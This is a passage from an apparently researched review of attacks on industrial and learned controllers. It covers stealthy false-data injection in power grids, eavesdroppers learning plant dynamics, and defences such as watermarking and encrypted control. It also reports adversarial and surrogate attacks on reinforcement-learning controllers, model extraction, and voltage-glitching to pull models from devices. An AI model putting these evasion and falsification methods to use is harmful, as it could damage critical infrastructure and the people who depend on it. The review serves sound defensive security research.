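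Blind attacks may also leave traces that a fully informed attacker would avoid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) improves the attack with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns the regular patterns in data. The improved attack passed the standard test more often than several earlier blind attacks. The paper also presents a detector that checks whether readings make sense around each closed loop of lines, and this consistently caught both the new attack and the older ones on several test grids. A falsification computed from the exact H would satisfy those loop relations, so keeping precise line data secret may still have some value if the operator runs a detector good enough to exploit the attacker's errors.

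### How fast an eavesdropper learns a plant

State estimation works on snapshots, whereas a controller has to deal with how a plant moves over time. The simplest model of this has a single number to learn. Let x be the difference between a heated tank's temperature and its target, and let

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where k counts time steps, u is the controller's correction and w is a random disturbance. The number a is the fraction of any deviation that would remain after one step if the controller did nothing. Suppose the controller applies u = −Ωx. The temperature then follows x(k+1) = ρ·x(k) + w(k), with ρ = a − Ω. A ρ near 0 means tight control, and a ρ near 1 means that deviations die away slowly.

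An eavesdropper who records both x and u can subtract u(k) from x(k+1). What remains is a·x(k) plus the disturbance, and fitting a straight line to it gives an estimate of a. After L steps the error of this estimate is the sum of w·x divided by the sum of x². If the disturbance has variance σ², then x has variance σ²/(1 − ρ²), and the typical error comes to

standard error ≈ √((1 − ρ²) ÷ L)

| Steps recorded (L) | Time at five minutes a step | Error if ρ = 0.5 | Error if ρ = 0.95 |
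|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 0.087 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 0.027 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 35 days | 0.0087 | 0.0031 |

The size of the disturbance doesn't affect how accurately the attacker can fit the line. A larger disturbance adds more noise to each measurement, but it also moves the temperature over a wider range, which makes the line easier to fit, and the two effects cancel. A loosely controlled plant is easier to learn than a tightly controlled one because its temperature varies over a wider range.

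The controller in this example is even easier to learn than the plant, since a single pair of x and u gives Ω. An attacker can learn less about a learned policy from logs, because they cover only the conditions in which the plant has operated. Experiments on neural controllers measure how much this limits the attacker.

An eavesdropper who sees only x can learn ρ but not a. For example, a plant with a = 1 and a controller with Ω = 0.5 produce the same temperatures as a plant with a = 1.4 and a controller with Ω = 0.9. The attacker needs a on its own, because ρ describes the plant only while the legitimate controller is running it. Concealing the policy clearly helps here because it stops someone who can read the sensors from separating the plant from the controller. This benefit disappears if the policy leaks or the attacker finds another way to see the commands, such as through the heater's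 electricity consumption.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows b, the amount by which each unit of u moves x. If b is unknown and the controller keeps setting u to the same multiple of x, the record of commands adds no new information, and the eavesdropper can again learn only a − bΩ. The ambiguity lasts until something else changes u, such as a new target temperature or an operator's manual correction. An attacker might also resolve it by looking up the heater's rating or deliberately disturbing the plant.

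### How long a forged signal can fool the controller

*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) examines how accurate an attacker's learned model has to be. The attacker listens for L steps, then takes over communication in both directions. It sends harmful commands to the plant and false measurements to the controller, generating the measurements from â, its estimate of the plant parameter a. The controller, which knows a exactly, computes y(k+1) − a·y(k) − u(k) from the measurements y it receives and checks that the variance of the result stays within a margin δ of the disturbance's normal variance.

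The forgery raises that variance by (â − a)² × P, where P is the average squared value of the invented measurements. The attacker therefore escapes detection over a long test if the error in â is smaller than √(δ/P). If the disturbance has variance 1, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.27. The typical error after 100 steps is 0.087, so eight hours of listening would usually be more than enough.

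Khojasteh and colleagues also proved a guaranteed minimum for the attacker's chance of success:

probability of escaping detection ≥ 1 − 2 ÷ (1 + δ/P)^(L/2)

For the heated tank, this comes to 3% after 20 steps and 95% after 100. In their own simulations, an attacker who had learned from eight steps escaped more often than one who replayed a recording of 20 steps.

With this variance test, a stricter alarm raises the defender's data needs more than the attacker's. If the defender cuts δ to a tenth, the attacker's error has to be about three times smaller to avoid detection, which takes ten times as much listening. But to keep false alarms at the same rate, the defender has to average over about a hundred times as many measurements.

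A second result limits what any attacker can do, whatever learning method it uses. Suppose that at the start the attacker knows only that a lies somewhere between −R and R. Then

probability of escaping detection ≤ (I + 1) ÷ log₂(R ÷ √(δ/P))

where I is the information, in bits, that the recorded signals carry about a. The denominator measures how much the attacker has to find out before the forgery is good enough. This is the quantity that concealment protects, and it can be small. In one of the paper's examples a lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the denominator is only 1.4 bits. Because it is a logarithm, doubling the attacker's initial uncertainty adds just one bit.

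A better detector reduces the attacker's advantage. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) proves limits, for every detection method, on how long a controller needs to recognise a forgery with a given confidence. It shows that an attacker who wants to stay hidden for twice as long has to listen for about twice as long. For the heated tank, the paper's formula implies that a detector needs roughly nine steps of forged data per step of listening to be about 95% sure. After 100 steps of listening, the forgery would last about three days, whereas the attacks on the four-tank rig did their damage in under three minutes.

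The controller can speed up detection by acting more forcefully, because larger movements make errors in the attacker's model easier to see. Rangi and colleagues found that the energy of the control signal has to be at least about

2σ² × ln(1/ε) ÷ ((â − a)² × D)

where D is the longest acceptable detection time and a smaller ε means higher confidence. Detecting the attack in half the time takes twice the energy. If the attacker has listened four times as long, the error in â is about half as large and the energy has to quadruple. Since the controller does not know when an attack will begin, it has to keep spending this energy all the time.

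### Learning by disturbing the plant

Eavesdroppers can learn only from the movements the plant happens to make, and a plant held steady at its target makes few informative ones. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that makes the plant move. The attacker starts with no model of the plant or the controller, but it can read and change both the commands and the measurements. It begins by adding small disturbances to the commands and uses what it has learned so far to remove their effects from the measurements before the measurements reach the controller. As its predictions improve, it can disturb the plant more strongly without setting off an alarm.

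In a simulation of an electric motor, the attacker had a complete description of the motor's behaviour after 45 samples. The attacker then made the motor swing back and forth while falsifying the measurements sent to the controller so that they stayed flat. Without the falsified measurements, every swing would have crossed the alarm threshold.

The figure of 45 samples depends heavily on the assumption that the plant has no noise, so it is not comparable with the hundreds or thousands in the table above. Without noise, an attacker could calculate the heated tank's a from a single step. Mattos and colleagues also assume a linear plant, an attacker who knows the alarm threshold, and an alarm that checks only the reported measurements, not the commands the motor receives. They proved that the attack stays hidden during the first probing and the final takeover, but their evidence for the main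 learning phase comes only from simulations. They add that a statistical test might recognise the pattern of steady, systematic probing.

Even so, an intruder who can write to the command channel can run tests, just as engineers can. The study therefore weakens a common argument for the defender's advantage, that engineers can choose informative test signals while an intruder has only data from normal operation.

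### Watermarks on the commands

An operator cannot change a plant's physical constants after they leak, so several defences from control theory add a secret that the operator can change.

The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied replay attacks. The standard defence against these attacks is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and looks for the effect in the measurements. An old recording contains an earlier random signal, so the expected effect is missing. The random signal is the secret, and the controller draws a new value at every step, so an attacker gains nothing from learning old values.

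A utility would have to choose between steady operation and quick detection, as the heated tank shows. A watermark one-fifth as strong as the natural disturbance increases the variance of the temperature by 4%. The controller then needs on the order of 200 steps, or about 17 hours at five minutes a step, to detect reliably that the watermark is missing. If the watermark were as strong as the disturbance, the controller could detect its absence within about 20 steps, but the variance would double.

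Watermarking fails against an attacker who can read the commands. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that such an attacker can include the watermark's effect in the fake measurements. The watermark may even help the attacker, because it moves u independently of x and so reveals how strongly commands act on the plant. Watermarking works best where the command channel is much better protected than the sensors.

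### Changing the grid's electrical properties

Moving target defence changes the plant itself. Some transmission lines have devices that can alter their reactance, which determines how power divides between parallel routes. Changing the reactance changes H, so a falsification that an attacker computed for the old grid may no longer fit. The defender keeps the devices' current settings secret. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies this idea to injections of the form a = Hc.

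The operator has to change the settings before an attacker can learn the new H. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, learning H took 1,000 snapshots. Collecting that many would take an attacker about three and a half days at one snapshot every five minutes, but just over an hour if the meters report every four seconds. Readings a few seconds apart are nearly identical and add less information, so the actual time is probably somewhere in between. Methods that need fewer measurements, like the one by Lakshminarayana and colleagues, shorten it further. Each change of settings can also raise costs by pushing power away from the cheapest routes.

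Changing reactance defends against this attack only where lines form loops, and only if the operator has devices on enough of those lines. At the junction described earlier, power in equals power out whatever the reactance of the lines, so the same falsification still works.

The control centre and the equipment in the field also need to agree on each new setting without the attacker finding out. They would normally use encryption, but *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2020) proposes hiding the messages in the plant's ordinary movements instead, where only someone with an accurate plant model can decode them. The scheme follows Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the control policy, but it also assumes that the defender has the better plant model. The paper justifies that second assumption on the grounds that an attacker cannot choose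 the test signals, but the attacker studied by Mattos and colleagues can.

### Controllers that give less away

An engineer can also design the controller so that its records are less informative. Yuan and Mo (2015) considered an attacker who has both the plant's measurements and its commands. They called this a known-plaintext attack, after the term in cryptography for an attack by someone who has both a message and its encrypted form. Their solution, as Khojasteh and colleagues describe it, is a low-rank controller, which moves its pumps and valves only in a few fixed combinations, so the records do not vary enough for an attacker to identify the system.

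The secret here is the system's dynamics, which nobody renews. The design is meant to hide them indefinitely, but it worsens control because the controller gives up some of the adjustments it could have made. It protects against eavesdroppers but not against an intruder who injects new combinations. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (2020) achieved similar confidentiality for the controller's internal state by using a controller that is unstable on its own, which plant engineers would usually avoid.

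Khojasteh and colleagues proposed adding a privacy-enhancing signal to the commands. It resembles a watermark, but the attacker can read it, and it is meant to make the attacker's estimate of a less accurate. In their simulations, random signals with 9 and 16 times the variance of the natural disturbance lowered the attacker's success for any given listening time. But with the controller they used, the signals also made typical deviations from the target about three and four times as large, respectively.

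Khojasteh and colleagues warn that adding more noise can also help the attacker, because a strong random signal can speed up learning by moving the plant over a wider range. They therefore derived a condition under which a signal is sure to lower their upper limit on the attacker's success. One family of signals that meets this condition cancels part of the plant's predictable movement, which leaves the attacker less to learn from, but it also raised the control cost in their example. Because the secret being protected, a, never changes, the defence can only delay an eavesdropper, even though the controller keeps changing the signal.

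### Camouflage while a controller is learning

A learned controller that trains on the real plant has to try varied actions to discover what works, and those actions also produce ideal data for an eavesdropper. Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, call this exploration the most vulnerable phase and propose a way to disguise it. While the algorithm explores, the designer feeds the plant an extra signal that depends on the plant's state and changes over time. An eavesdropper who fits a model to the visible signals gets the combined behaviour of the plant and the extra signal. The designer knows the extra signal and can allow for it, so the algorithm still learns the right controller.

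The secret is the rule that generates the extra signal. It must stay hidden throughout exploration and then change or disappear, so that the eavesdropper's model no longer matches the plant. Mukherjee and Adetola's method does not make the finished controller worse, but the plant behaves differently during training. They advise operators to use a simulator or old records to check that its movements will stay within bounds.

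The disguise fails if the attacker can reach the internal point where the designer adds the signal. It also protects only the exploration phase. An attacker who starts listening later sees the real plant, although its steadier operation reveals less. A controller trained entirely on a simulator, like the one at Yokkaichi, does not expose the plant through exploration. A product that keeps learning in service might, if it experiments with its actions, and it would need the disguise for as long as those experiments continued.

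### Computing on encrypted signals

Ordinary encryption protects signals travelling between a plant and its controller, but the controller must decrypt them to use them. If the controller runs in someone else's cloud, the cloud's owner can then read them. Encrypted control avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The cloud receives encrypted measurements, computes an encrypted command and returns it to the plant, which holds the key. *Encrypted control for networked systems* (2020) explains that most of these schemes assume an "honest-but-curious" platform, whose operator carries out the computation correctly but tries to learn from the data.

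Of the defences in this section, encrypted control is the closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. The secret is an ordinary key, which the operator can replace without changing the plant or the policy. The key has to resist attack for as long as the information it protects is useful. *Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems* (2021) bases the key's length on how many samples an attacker needs to identify the system and how long it would take to decipher them. A plant's dynamics may stay the same for decades, so even after the operator changes the key, an attacker who breaks a ten-year-old key may recover a model that still works from old recordings.

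Arithmetic on encrypted numbers is far slower than normal arithmetic, and a longer key makes it slower still. The delay may be acceptable for a linear controller that acts every few minutes. Encryption is harder to use with a neural network, which performs many more operations, including some that homomorphic encryption can only approximate.

Encrypted control also does not stop an attacker from tampering with a sensor before its reading is encrypted, or from taking over the computer at the plant that holds the key. A dishonest cloud provider might return the wrong command. With many homomorphic schemes, it could double an encrypted command without being able to read it. The plant therefore also needs a way to check that each command is genuine.

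## Experiments on attacking controllers whose internals are hidden

The results from control theory mostly concern linear plants, which an eavesdropper can describe with a few numbers. A neural network policy might be much harder to predict. Several research groups have tested this by training a controller, withholding its weights from a simulated attacker and measuring the harm the attacker could still do. To show how much concealment reduces that harm, researchers also need to test an otherwise identical attacker who has the weights, but few studies do this.

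### Cutting power lines on a simulated grid

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on grid controllers, described in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They attacked controllers from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which teams train controllers for simulated transmission grids. These controllers reroute power by changing how lines connect inside substations, and they adjust generator output. A full run covers three days in 864 five-minute steps, but it ends early if the grid blacks out.

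The attacker in this study disconnects power lines rather than falsifying readings. It can act at most once every 50 steps (about four hours) and can choose from only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would have caused an immediate blackout whatever the controller did. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too, rewarding it with the negative of the controller's reward.

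The experiments used a standard 14-bus test network and two larger grids, each with 36 substations and 59 lines, drawn from the 118-bus network. The first trials were white-box, meaning the attacker trained against the same controller it would later attack. The KAIST and PARL teams won two rounds of the competition in 2020.

| Controller and grid | Steps before blackout, no attack | Random line cuts | Cuts learned against this controller |
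|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 buses | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, larger grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, larger grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

On the larger grid, an attacker that knew nothing about the KAIST controller and cut lines at random shortened its run by 683 steps. An attacker trained against the controller shortened the run by only another 20. Training helped more against PARL, which lasted 104 steps under random cuts but only 7 under a trained attacker's cuts.

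To test whether hiding a controller's internals protects it, Pan and colleagues then trained attackers against one controller and used them on others. NANYANG finished third in the round that KAIST won, and D3QN is a simple baseline that comes with the competition software. The table again shows the number of steps before blackout.

| Attacker trained against | KAIST attacked | NANYANG attacked | D3QN attacked |
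|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker that had practised on KAIST blacked out the grid run by NANYANG after 98 steps, sooner than the attacker that had practised on NANYANG. Pan and colleagues think it had learned which lines are critical to the grid rather than the quirks of one controller. They concluded that obfuscating the code or protecting the training algorithm "is not a sufficient defense method" for grid operators.

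The conclusion holds for attackers with a good surrogate, but one that practised on a poor surrogate, the weak D3QN controller, barely shortened NANYANG's runs. KAIST lasted 444 steps against it, compared with 55 under random cuts in the first set of trials (which scored runs slightly differently). A bad surrogate can therefore be worse than none, and an attacker on a real grid might not know whether its surrogate was good until it attacked.

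The attacker also had a perfect simulator of the target grid and could see the whole state of the network at every step. The study therefore shows that hiding a policy gives little protection when the attacker has a model of the grid. Keeping both the policy and the model secret might protect a grid better, although the work on learning grid models from meter readings suggests that the model is hard to keep secret.

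### False vehicles at a traffic signal

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, varied what the attacker knows while keeping its access mostly the same. They attacked a learned controller for a simulated copy of a real intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller picks one of eight signal phases, using radio reports from vehicles and roadside equipment of how many vehicles are queuing in each lane and how long the first one has waited. An attacker with stolen or compromised credentials can add false vehicles to the reported queues in the two incoming lanes of one of the four roads.

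The table gives the average wait when attackers may add up to ten false vehicles per lane.

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | about 5 s |
| Random | No knowledge; adds random numbers of vehicles on one road | about 10 s |
| Surrogate | Has watched one road's queues and the signal phases; adds vehicles on that road | 15–16 s |
| Fixed rule | No knowledge; always reports the maximum on one road | about 17 s |
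| Realistic white-box | Has the weights; adds vehicles on one road | about 17 s |
| Unrealistic white-box | Has the weights; can raise or lower every reading on all four roads | about 56 s |

Because the surrogate saw only one road, it correctly predicted the controller's choice of phase 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate that saw all four. The more accurate surrogate was hardly more useful for the attack. At ten vehicles per lane, it led to an average wait of 16.7 seconds, compared with 15.4 for the less accurate one, and at twenty vehicles per lane the less accurate one did slightly more damage.

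Knowing the controller's internals helped so little because the attacker had only one useful strategy. The controller gives a road more green time when its queue is longer, and the other roads wait. An attacker who can only add vehicles to the reported queues therefore does best by adding as many as possible at nearly every step. The white-box attacker used the controller's gradient to work this out, and produced roughly the same false report as an attacker who had never seen the controller. Random inflation was less effective, probably because it seldom added as many vehicles as the attacker was allowed.

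The surrogate did let the attacker choose between delaying everyone and getting more green time for its own road. With it, the attacker had to falsify only 77% of the reports, while the fixed rule falsified all of them. Saleh and colleagues also tried attacking only when the surrogate indicated a close decision, but this rule acted at about 4% of steps and left the average wait unchanged.

The attacker who caused waits of 56 seconds is the most interesting one for concealment. Unlike the realistic white-box attacker, it could alter every reading in either direction. Saleh and colleagues did not test an attacker with the same access but without the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra 39 seconds came from knowing the controller. Knowledge of the policy may matter a good deal when an attacker has so many possible falsifications to choose from.

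The researchers also trained five new controllers with the same procedure but different random starting points. Under attack at ten vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and all five controllers got worse. The controller in the main experiment was therefore more vulnerable than most, but replacing its weights would not have removed the weakness. This is some evidence against treating weights as a replaceable secret.

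Even with twenty false vehicles per lane, the attacked controller kept waits below 30 seconds, while a signal running on a fixed timetable at the same intersection produced average waits of 38.9 seconds. Only the unrealistic attacker made the controller perform worse than the fixed timetable. The harm was unevenly spread. At ten false vehicles per lane, waits on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while those on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The results come from one intersection, and they held when Saleh and colleagues raised or lowered traffic by 20%.

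### Attacks planned from recordings

Cutting a line and faking a queue are crude attacks. Concealment should help more when the attacker can make only small changes to many sensor readings, because a harmful combination is much harder to guess. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested this case on controllers trained to do a task while obeying a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary that a vehicle must not cross.

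The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of a controller working normally and a simulator of the same task, including the task's reward. It never saw the controller's weights, did not test any inputs on the controller beforehand, and had no list of unsafe situations. It used the recordings and the simulator to build a model of how the vehicle moves, a surrogate policy, and a score for how far a situation departs from those a safe controller stays in. It then searched for small changes to the surrogate's inputs that would lead it towards a high score, and made the same changes to the real controller's inputs.

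Fan and colleagues tested this attack on five simulated tasks, two with cars, two with drones and one in a more detailed driving simulator. Without the attack, the controllers almost never broke their safety rules. At the largest falsification in the main comparison, one car and one drone each broke them for about 256 of 300 steps. The attack was weaker on the other tasks, causing about 125 unsafe steps for the second car, 55 for the second drone, and 12 in the driving simulator, where an episode can last 1,001 steps.

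An operator who judged the controllers by reward alone would have seen little wrong. In the driving simulator, the controller earned nearly as much reward under attack as without it. As the falsifications grew, the first drone's reward and violations both rose.

Fan and colleagues also used recordings of one controller to attack another that they or others had trained independently for the same task. Across 11 such pairs, the median damage was 1.03 times what the attacker achieved with the target's own recordings. Attacks based on recordings of ordinary controllers also worked against controllers trained with several hardening methods, doing more damage than random noise in 40 of 54 comparisons. If this holds for industrial plants, a utility gains little by keeping its logs secret when another utility with the same kind of process publishes its own.

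That is a large assumption. Fan and colleagues did not test transfer between different tasks or between vehicles that respond differently, and two water works may differ in their pipes and pumps more than two copies of a simulated car. In their tests, transfer also failed in one direction for one pair. The other simulated studies have the same limitation. Each attacker practised on the simulator that the researchers later used to score the attack, or on data from it, whereas a real intruder's simulator would differ from the plant it imitates.

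### What withholding the weights cost the attacker

Fan and colleagues ran their attack through the target's own network and through the surrogate, mostly in separate experiments. The table compares the results for four tasks at the same size of falsification. Each entry is the average number of unsafe steps per episode, out of at most 300, over 50 episodes for the surrogate and 20 for the target's own network.

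| Task | Random noise | Surrogate, weights hidden | Target's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car, driving a corridor | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone, circling | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone, flying a corridor | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Hiding the weights reduced the damage by 4% in the first task, 17% in the second, 37% in the third and 75% in the fourth. The 75% figure overstates the benefit because the surrogate attack did less harm in that task than random noise. An attacker who noticed this would switch to noise, and concealment would then cut the damage by about half. The benefit varied widely even though the four controllers were similar, and nobody could have predicted from their designs which ones secrecy would protect.

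The same study includes a trial on a physical robot, the only target in these attack experiments outside a simulator. The robot, a small wheeled vehicle, used a camera to drive around an indoor track under a policy trained on the robot itself. Its software condensed the camera picture and the measured motion into a set of numbers, which the attack altered. Fan and colleagues scored each segment of 300 steps by the share of steps in which the robot drove or turned too fast, or had already left the track. This share was 9.0% without an attack, and random changes of the same size made no difference.

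The experiments used two attack methods, each with and without access to the weights. The general-purpose method pushes the policy's action as far as it can from the normal one, in any direction. The purpose-built method, described above, pushes towards unsafe situations.

| Method | Cost with the weights | Left the track | Cost without the weights | Left the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 83.9% | 5 of 5 | 34.7% | 4 of 10 |
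| Purpose-built | 81.9% | 5 of 5 | 65.2% | 17 of 19 |

This trial is the best available measurement of how much concealment helps. Against the general-purpose method, concealment lowered the average loss by 49.2 percentage points, which chance alone would very rarely produce (p = 0.005). After subtracting the 9% loss that occurs without any attack, concealment prevented about two-thirds of the damage. Against the purpose-built method, it lowered the loss by 16.8 points, or a little under a quarter of the damage. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in four (p = 0.24), so the trial does not establish that concealment helped against this method. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it had only five segments in each condition where the attacker had the weights.

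The two methods had nearly identical effects when the attacker had the controller's weights, but their effects differed greatly when it did not. Concealment therefore protected the robot mainly against attackers who had not adapted to it. The attacker chooses the method, and Fan and colleagues have now published the one that works better without the weights. Even with full access, a third method, which used the controller's internal estimate of future safety cost, drove the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 segments, fewer than the purpose-built attack did with no access.

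The robot trial also shows that the black-box assumption can be odd. To change the condensed picture, an attacker has to be inside the software that processes the camera's output, and in this experiment the attack ran on the same workstation as the policy. An attacker with that access could often copy the weights too. An attacker who tampers with a remote gauge or its cable is a more natural example of someone who can alter the inputs without having the weights. Fan and colleagues did not try the equivalent attack of fooling the camera itself.

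In every study of falsified readings discussed here, the attacker has some such write access from the start, usually at every time step. The experiments measure how much concealment helps after an intruder has got in, but not how often intruders get in.

### Larger falsifications and the chance of detection

Concealment may also force the attacker to make larger changes, which an operator is more likely to notice. The best evidence for this comes from Broda-Milian and colleagues, who studied controllers that decide when to charge and discharge a battery in a simulated building. The simulation uses recorded weather and electricity data.

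An attacker with the weights could raise one controller's electricity use by nearly 10% without changing any reading by more than 3% of its range. A statistical test comparing the whole set of false readings with the true ones detected no difference. Comparing each reading with the one before it did reveal the attack, but this required the true readings, which a real operator would not have.

The attacker did not have the weights, so it trained a surrogate on past observations and actions. Results for two controllers indicate roughly how much this hindered the attack. One controller could set any rate of charge for the battery, and the other had to choose from 20 fixed actions.

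| | Any rate | 20 fixed actions |
|---|---|---|
| With the weights, falsifying by 5% | 24% more electricity than a building with no controller | 4% less than a building with no controller |
| Without the weights, falsification needed to use as much as a building with no controller | about 6% | about 13% |

Both controllers originally saved around 12%, so the second row shows what it took to eliminate those savings. Random noise had no significant effect even at 20%. The surrogate was therefore essential in this building, whereas a fixed rule did just as well at the traffic signal. The number of readings probably explains the difference. The battery controller takes 31, and an attacker has to shift many of them in the right combination of directions.

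Broda-Milian and colleagues found that falsifications above 3% were statistically detectable. Even an attacker with the weights could not wipe out the savings within that limit, so a good detector had a chance of catching any attack that wiped them out, whether or not the weights were hidden. Hiding the weights meant that the attacker needed even larger changes, which are probably easier to catch. Without such a detector, hiding the weights only adds to the attacker's effort, and adds very little if the attacker already controls the readings.

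The comparison also overstates the benefit of concealment. The white-box attacker refined each falsification over up to 100 rounds, while the black-box attacker used a simpler, single-step method. Broda-Milian and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler method needs larger changes for the same effect. An attacker could also refine falsifications against a surrogate for 100 rounds, so part of the gap in the table reflects the choice of method and not the lack of access to the weights.

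### Misleading a hidden detector

Operators can hide the software that detects attacks as well as the software that runs the plant. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked a learned detector of this kind. When someone damages transmission lines and blocks measurements from the surrounding area, the detector uses readings from the rest of the grid to work out which lines are down. It combines the outputs of three neural networks of different designs.

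The attacker damages the lines, blocks the local measurements and falsifies a few readings at the edge of the blocked area to mislead the detector. It knows the layout and electrical properties of the lines in the target area, but not the rest of the grid. It trains a surrogate on past detector outputs that it has eavesdropped on, without submitting any trial inputs. In simulations, the surrogate agreed with the real detector about 88% of the time on a 30-bus grid and 89% on a 118-bus grid.

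On each grid, the attacker could change up to nine readings, each by at most 25%. Among the cases in which the real detector had found every damaged line before the readings were falsified, Ren and colleagues found that it now missed at least one line in 74% on the small grid and 46% on the large one. When the readings were falsified at random, the figure was about 25% on both grids. The real detector also raised more false alarms about intact lines.

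Two rival methods sent trial readings to the real detector while planning and adjusted the attack according to its outputs, which the surrogate attack could not do. Blocking trial readings would therefore have stopped them but not the surrogate attack. Ren and colleagues compared the methods on two grids, with five limits on the number of falsified readings for each. The surrogate attack reduced the detector's accuracy more in eight of the ten settings. The exceptions were on the small grid with 12 or 15 falsified readings, where live feedback gave an advantage.

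The study has no attacker who knows the detector's weights, so it can't measure how much protection comes from hiding them. The eavesdropper also had informative records, which came from simulated attack scenarios and included the detector's numerical confidence for each line as well as its verdicts. Physical attacks on real grid lines are rare, so someone listening to a real control centre would mostly record the detector reporting that nothing was wrong. A surrogate trained on those records might learn very little about how the detector behaves in an emergency.

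### Rebuilding the controller from its behaviour

The attacks above need only a surrogate that resembles the controller closely enough for the attacker to plan with. Recovering the policy is harder, because the copy must match the controller in conditions the attacker has never seen.

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) describes an attack that uses knowledge of the reward to infer a controller's hidden policy. Training adjusts the weights θ until the expected total reward J(θ) stops rising, so the finished policy is at or near a peak of J. An attacker who roughly knows the reward and how the plant responds can calculate approximately where the peaks are before observing the controller, and each peak is a candidate for the hidden policy. The attacker then watches the real controller and discards every candidate that would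 have acted differently.

Sajid and colleagues tried this on two standard exercises. In the first, a network with only 11 adjustable numbers balances a pendulum. The calculation produced 2,047 candidates. They then watched the controller for 150 steps in each of 25 runs from different starting points, which left between 1 and 13 candidates per run, about four on average. In the run they describe in detail, one of the two remaining candidates stayed within 0.037 of the real controller's action across the range of conditions they sampled, which was within their allowed error of 0.04.

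In the second exercise, a small car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. There were 9,136 candidates, and 150 observations left about six on average. The match was looser than in the first exercise, with the best candidate off by up to 0.46 on a throttle scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. In one run, three candidates remained, and all three matched the controller to within the allowed error along the drive that the attacker had watched. One of them exceeded that error elsewhere, which the attacker could not have discovered by observation alone.

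The method will not work as it stands on a controller of realistic size. It begins by sampling possible weights across a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights. With just two values for each weight, a network with 11 weights has 2,048 combinations, and one with 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹. The policy network in the traffic-signal experiment, which is small by current standards, has nearly 5,800 weights. The mathematical guarantee that some candidate is close to the real policy also requires a known bound on the errors in the attacker's model of the reward and the plant.

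Even so, the attacker in the study made up for a very short recording by knowing the reward and the plant. A vendor that keeps its weights secret but announces the aims of its reward may therefore be protecting the wrong information.

There is little research on extracting reinforcement-learning policies compared with extracting classifiers, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences. One of the few methods it describes, Stealthy Imitation, sends inputs to a hidden policy and gradually changes them until they resemble those the policy receives in normal operation. Few outsiders could send inputs to a working plant's controller in this way. Another method identifies the algorithm that trained a policy from sequences of its actions, and the attacker then uses that algorithm to train a better copy. If this works on industrial controllers,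 an attacker could also learn the training algorithm by observing a controller in operation.

### Taking the network out of the device

An attacker who can get hold of the device that runs a policy may be able to recover the policy itself instead of imitating it. Vendors put neural networks in phones, cars and industrial equipment so that these devices can work without a connection, and every unit sold contains a copy of the network. The attacker has to extract the program from the device and then reconstruct the network from it.

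The first step, obtaining a copy of the model, is often easy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites a study that analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 machine-learning models. According to the review, tools now automate the reuse of such models, and existing protections, including encryption and code obfuscation, have not been enough to stop them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examines the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. Apple does not document their file format and stores them across dozens of private folders, but the researchers collected them from firmware images and devices. Models in industrial controllers could be collected in a similar way if the maker sends firmware updates to its customers.

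Some manufacturers lock the hardware. Tesla's driving computer is a useful example because it runs learned models that help control a heavy machine, and its security features protect the code and models from competitors. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe gaining full control of the computer by disturbing its power supply. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reports that this let them extract arbitrary code, user data and a cryptographic key unique to that computer. The attack requires physical possession of the computer, which a thief, a dishonest contractor or a buyer of second-hand equipment would have.

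Even after an attacker obtains the program, the network may still be hard to read. Many vendors use a special compiler to turn the network into machine code that runs efficiently on a small processor, and this code contains no list of layers and weights. Liu, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, showed that compiling a network does not protect it enough, at least for programs written for the x86 processors found in most desktop computers. Their tool recovered a network's structure and weights nearly identical to the originals, and they used the results to strengthen attacks that use misleading inputs.

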